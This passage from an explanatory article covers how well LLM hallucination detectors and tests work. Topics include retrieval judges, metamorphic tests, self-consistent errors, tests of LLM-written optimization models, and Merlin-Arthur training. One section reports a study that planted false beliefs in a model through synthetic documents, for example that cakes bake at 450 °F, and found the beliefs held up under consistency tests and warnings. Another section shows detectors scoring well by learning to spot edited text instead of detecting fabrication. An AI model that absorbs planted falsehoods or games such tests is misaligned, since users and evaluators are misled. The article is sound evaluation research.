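A benchmark that always supplies the right passage would yield only the 91% score, which doesn't show how difficult detection is when a system has to find its own evidence. The 35% score is close to the 33% that a detector would get by giving every answer the same label. If the judge called nearly every answer fabricated because the passage didn't support it, it was right about the passage but raised false alarms on the correct answers.

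The items were unusually hard because Kwok and colleagues kept only fabrications that a judge had preferred to the correct answer. Some were also doubtful, because reviewers confirmed a factual error in only 86% of a sample.

The usual workarounds helped little on these items. A standard entailment checker scored 57% even when given the right passage. A method that split answers into parts scored 56.7%, slightly below the 57.4% that the same small model scored with a plain prompt and a few examples. When judges saw both answers and had to pick the fabricated one, they picked the same answer in both orders only 51% to 54% of the time. A tester who uses such comparisons should present the answers in both orders and discard verdicts that change with the order.

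Abstaining when the evidence looked doubtful worked better. Kwok and colleagues mixed right and wrong passages in equal numbers and measured how many distinctive words each passage shared with the question. When the detector answered only if the overlap was high, its score rose from 61% to 74%, and 99% of the cases it answered had the right passage. Since half the passages were wrong, it must have left about half the cases or more for people to check. The wrong passages were also easy to recognize, with an average similarity to the question of 0.03, against 0.37 for the right ones. A real search engine's wrong passages would usually be on the right topic, so this filter would catch fewer of them.

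## Fabrications that pass the tests

Most metamorphic relations only require a model's answers to be consistent with one another, and false answers can be as consistent as true ones. A person can inspect a false alarm and dismiss it, but when a model passes every test, the tests flag nothing for a person to inspect.

### A false belief held consistently

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B. For each belief, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on them along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of their 24 false statements was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F).

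Suppose a tester questions a model that has learned this:

| Test | Question or statement | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | At what temperature do bakers usually bake cakes? | 450 °F | – |
| Rewording | "The usual oven temperature for a cake is 450 °F." | Yes | Pass |
| Negation | "The usual oven temperature for a cake is not 450 °F." | No | Pass |
| Conversion | What is the usual temperature in Celsius? | About 232 °C | Pass |
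| Derived comparison | Do cakes usually need more than 400 °F? | Yes | Pass |
| Derived consequence | Is an oven that only reaches 400 °F hot enough for a typical cake? | No | Pass |

MetaQA would give this answer a score of 0, the best possible. All the later answers follow correctly from the first, so comparing them can't reveal that the first is false.

The answers in the table are invented, but the experiments make them plausible. The trained models generally applied their false beliefs in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates several steps removed from them, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. The models also kept most of the beliefs after a warning that their training had included something false, and after four rounds of argument with Claude 4 Sonnet.

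Beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A tester is therefore more likely to catch a false belief by connecting it to facts the model has learned well. Checking the belief against an outside source, such as a database of recipes, is more reliable.

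Models also make consistent errors that nobody planted. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models are old, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

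The researchers then measured how well two methods separated wrong answers from right ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover four models and two datasets.

| | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy failed on the self-consistent errors, as expected. Asking the model to judge its own answer still helped somewhat, which is consistent with MetaQA catching some of the stable errors that SelfCheckGPT missed.

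Checking answers with a different model may help more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on a second model's internal state as it read the first model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised detection of self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The classifier needs labelled examples, and a second model won't help with a myth that both models have learned.

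### What abstaining after a deletion leaves untested

A deletion test covers only answers that should come from the context. Suppose a clinic's chatbot abstains correctly after all 500 deletions from its patient leaflets. A patient then asks about a drug that the leaflets don't cover, and the clinic allows the chatbot to answer from general knowledge. The 500 results don't show whether it will invent a side effect, because none of those tests allowed it to answer that way. To cover such answers, the tester needs questions without a context and some way to check the claims.

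A model that always abstains would pass all 500 tests too, and any rewording test as well, so the tester still needs control edits.

### Relations that mathematics guarantees

In some fields, the tester can at least be sure that the relations hold. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) tested language models that turn word problems into optimization models. An optimization model is a set of equations and limits that a standard program, called a solver, uses to find the best plan.

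One of their relations is that extra capacity can never make the best plan worse, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. For example, suppose a firm must deliver 100 parcels as cheaply as possible. A van costs $3 per parcel and a courier costs $5, and the courier can take at most 40 parcels. The cheapest plan is to send everything by van, for $300. Now suppose the language model writes "at least 40" instead of "at most 40".

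1. **Source input.** The solver sends 40 parcels by courier and 60 by van, for $380.
2. **Transformation.** The tester raises the courier's capacity from 40 to 50.
3. **Execution.** The solver now sends 50 parcels each way, for $400.
4. **Check.** Extra capacity has raised the cost, so the optimization model is certainly wrong.

The tester never needed to know that the right answer was $300. But if the prices were swapped, the same mistake would pass the test. The solver would send all 100 parcels by the cheaper courier for $300, when the true minimum would be $420, and raising the limit from 40 to 50 would not change its answer.

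#### Errors that no such test can find

Li and Hai also prove that some errors pass every test that changes only the affected number. Suppose a mix-up of units makes the optimization model multiply one number by ten wherever it appears, so that it treats the courier's price of $5 as $50. If the tester raises the price to $6, the model uses $60, and the total cost stays the same or rises, as it should. The test misses the error because the price is wrong by the same factor before and after the change.

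A test that changes two numbers can sometimes find it. Suppose the firm has no van and can send all its parcels by either of two couriers, which differ only in price: the first charges $5 and the second $6. Swapping the prices shouldn't affect the total, because the firm would still use the cheaper courier. The faulty model multiplies the first courier's price by ten, so it compares $50 with $6 before the swap and $60 with $5 after it. Its best price therefore changes from $6 to $5, which is a violation.

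Other errors pass all the tests. Multiplying the whole cost formula by two is undetectable, but harmless, because the cheapest plan stays the same. An unnecessary limit is also undetectable if it doesn't affect the result for any input the tester tries, but it could still matter for other inputs.

The experiments matched the proofs. The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct optimization models, whereas an earlier method that looks for suspiciously small changes in the result flagged 54.9% of them. Li and Hai then inserted errors:

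| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Minimizing instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100% |
| Reversed limit, such as "at least" for "at most" | 73.3% |
| Missing limit | 42.9% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% |
| Whole cost or profit formula doubled | 0% |
| Unnecessary limit that never matters | 0% |

Some errors left the final answer correct, so an answer key would have missed them. The tests caught 40.4% of these errors.

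These rates depend on the tester having a reliable description of the problem. When the tests relied on the language model's own description instead, detection of missing limits fell from 42.9% to zero, because nothing else recorded that the limits should exist.

#### What carries over to language

The mathematical guarantee against false alarms holds only if the word problem is read correctly, for example by recognizing that 40 is a capacity and not a requirement. In one experiment, a language model did this reading, and the tests flagged 155 optimization models whose final answers were right. Li and Hai checked each case and traced 77% of the flags to misreadings of the text. The other 23% were real faults.

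The limits on detection carry over, at least by analogy. The belief about cakes resembles the number multiplied by ten, because every answer shifts together and the relations between them survive. A fixed set of tests also covers only the questions it includes. Doubling a cost formula leaves the best plan unchanged, but that reassurance doesn't carry over, because a baker who follows a consistent false belief burns the cake.

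### Training to the test

Developers can train models on the same kinds of edits that testers use. A model's scores may then rise because it has learned to recognize edited text, even though it is no less likely to fabricate from an unedited document.

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for part of this argument. It examines systems that score whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. For example, if one passage states that Ann Reed directed a film and another that Ann Reed was born in Leeds, the two form a chain that shows where the director was born. The researchers broke such chains by changing the name in the second passage, for instance to Carla Voss. As a control, they changed the name in both passages, which leaves the chain intact.

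They trained several systems based on Qwen3.8 27B to prefer original passages to broken ones. Some ranked the original higher in 97% to nearly 100% of pairs. But the trained systems also preferred the original to the intact control, an edited version that still settles the question, in 81% to 94% of pairs. The systems had evidently learned to react to the editing itself. The simplest one couldn't tell the control from the broken version at all. An untrained version of the same model ranked the original above the broken version least often, in 89% of pairs, but it reacted more to the broken chain than to the editing.

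The control exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it changes two passages while the broken version changes only one. On one dataset, the trained systems reacted strongly to broken chains as well as to editing. On another, five of six again reacted mainly to editing, but the untrained model no longer did clearly better. None of these systems wrote answers, so the study shows how a score can mislead but doesn't measure fabrication.

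A tester can check whether a model has merely memorized the test items by making a familiar type of edit to new documents. To check whether the model has learned to spot that type of edit, the tester needs a type that the developer didn't use in training. One of the systems trained on changed names scored 99% on changed names but 77% when Han and colleagues removed a passage instead, compared with 94% for the untrained model.

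Even a high score on a new type of edit can mislead if the edit leaves obvious traces. A simple program that looked only at features such as length and shared words detected deleted passages 92% of the time, but changed names only 57%. The most convincing test would use documents that were incomplete from the start, since they contain no traces of editing, but someone would have to label which questions they don't answer.

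### The Merlin-Arthur approach

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, make edits part of the training and use the results to calculate a guarantee. Most of them work at the German company Aleph Alpha. Their method has three parts, named after characters from Arthurian legend:

- **Arthur** is the language model, which must answer a question from a context or reply "Reject".
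- **Merlin** is a procedure that hides the least useful parts of the context and keeps the evidence.
- **Morgana** is a procedure that hides parts of the context to make Arthur answer wrongly.

The program chooses what to hide by masking one sentence or word at a time and measuring how Arthur's probabilities change. It repeats this throughout training, so the edits adapt to Arthur's current weaknesses. Morgana's version works like a deletion test and Merlin's like a control edit. Arthur receives the text without a label showing which procedure prepared it, so it can't succeed by always answering or always rejecting.

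#### The bound and its assumptions

Let c be the share of Merlin's versions on which Arthur fails to answer correctly, and s the share of Morgana's on which it gives a wrong answer instead of the right one or "Reject". The precision q measures how reliably the selected evidence points to the right answer. The bound is approximately

q ≥ 1 − c − s / (1 − c + s)

If both error rates are 10%, q is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1/1, or 0.8. The researchers convert this to information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The evidence then carries at least

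1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) ≈ 0.28 bits

about the right answer. This is a guarantee about how informative the evidence is, and despite the paper's title, it doesn't limit how often Arthur will fabricate in normal use. It also concerns faithfulness to the context, not factuality.

The bound comes from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), which dealt with classifiers. The full version has three more terms:

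q ≥ 1 − c − (ks/a) / (1 − c + ks/(aB))

The short version assumes that all three equal 1:

- **a** is Morgana's success at finding persuasive selections, relative to Merlin's. Setting it to 1 assumes that Morgana is at least as capable.
- **k** measures how unevenly telling features are spread between the two classes. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) warns that if k is large, Merlin can rely on uninformative features while both error rates stay low.
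- **B** is the ratio of the class sizes, so 1 means that the classes are balanced.

The theorem also requires two classes, so Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and everything else as the other. Treating the two classes as equally likely is a considerable simplification for questions with countless possible answers.

The assumption about Morgana matters most for testers. The formula implies that if Morgana misses selections that would have fooled Arthur, the measured s is too low and the guarantee is too high. With both error rates at 10% and a Morgana half as capable as Merlin, a is 0.5 and the guarantee falls from 0.28 to 0.14 bits. Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations*, a September 2026 article on Aleph Alpha's website, says instead that a weak Morgana only makes the guarantee pessimistic. It also reports that the method's choice of sentences agreed closely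 with an exhaustive search, which is better reassurance.

#### Results

The gains were clearest on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions to learn from. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer on Morgana's versions, counting only questions that the model could answer from the full context.

| | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
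| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 26% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 28% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 24% | 92% |

After Merlin-Arthur training, accuracy on unedited contexts was two or three percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. On Merlin's versions, it was five to eight points lower, so the models had become somewhat more cautious. The gains didn't extend to every dataset. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B avoided wrong answers 85% of the time after Merlin-Arthur training and 92% after ordinary fine-tuning.

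The published guarantees are harder to trust. For Llama 3.2 1B on TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning and Merlin-Arthur training produced the same rounded success rates, 99% with Merlin and 91% with Morgana. The formula gives about 0.55 for both, but the paper lists 0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.29 for Merlin-Arthur training. The listed values must depend on something other than these success rates.

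The HotpotQA result could also reflect training to the test, because Morgana prepared both the training and the test material. Parcalabescu describes a test without this weakness. Its 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline are based on real case files, which leave 22 of them open. Aleph Alpha had trained its 30-billion-parameter model on very different data. The model identified 20 of the 22 open questions as open, compared with 11 for the same model without Merlin-Arthur training. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each identified 16, and Claude Opus 5 identified 6.

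This is the best evidence here that training on artificial deletions can help with real gaps, although all the questions come from one project and each model answered only once. Aleph Alpha's model gave only 5 wrong verdicts, but it also abstained on at least 11 of the 78 questions that the files did answer. This follows because Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system overall despite 15 wrong verdicts, so it was right on at most 85 of the 100 questions, and Aleph Alpha's model was right on fewer.
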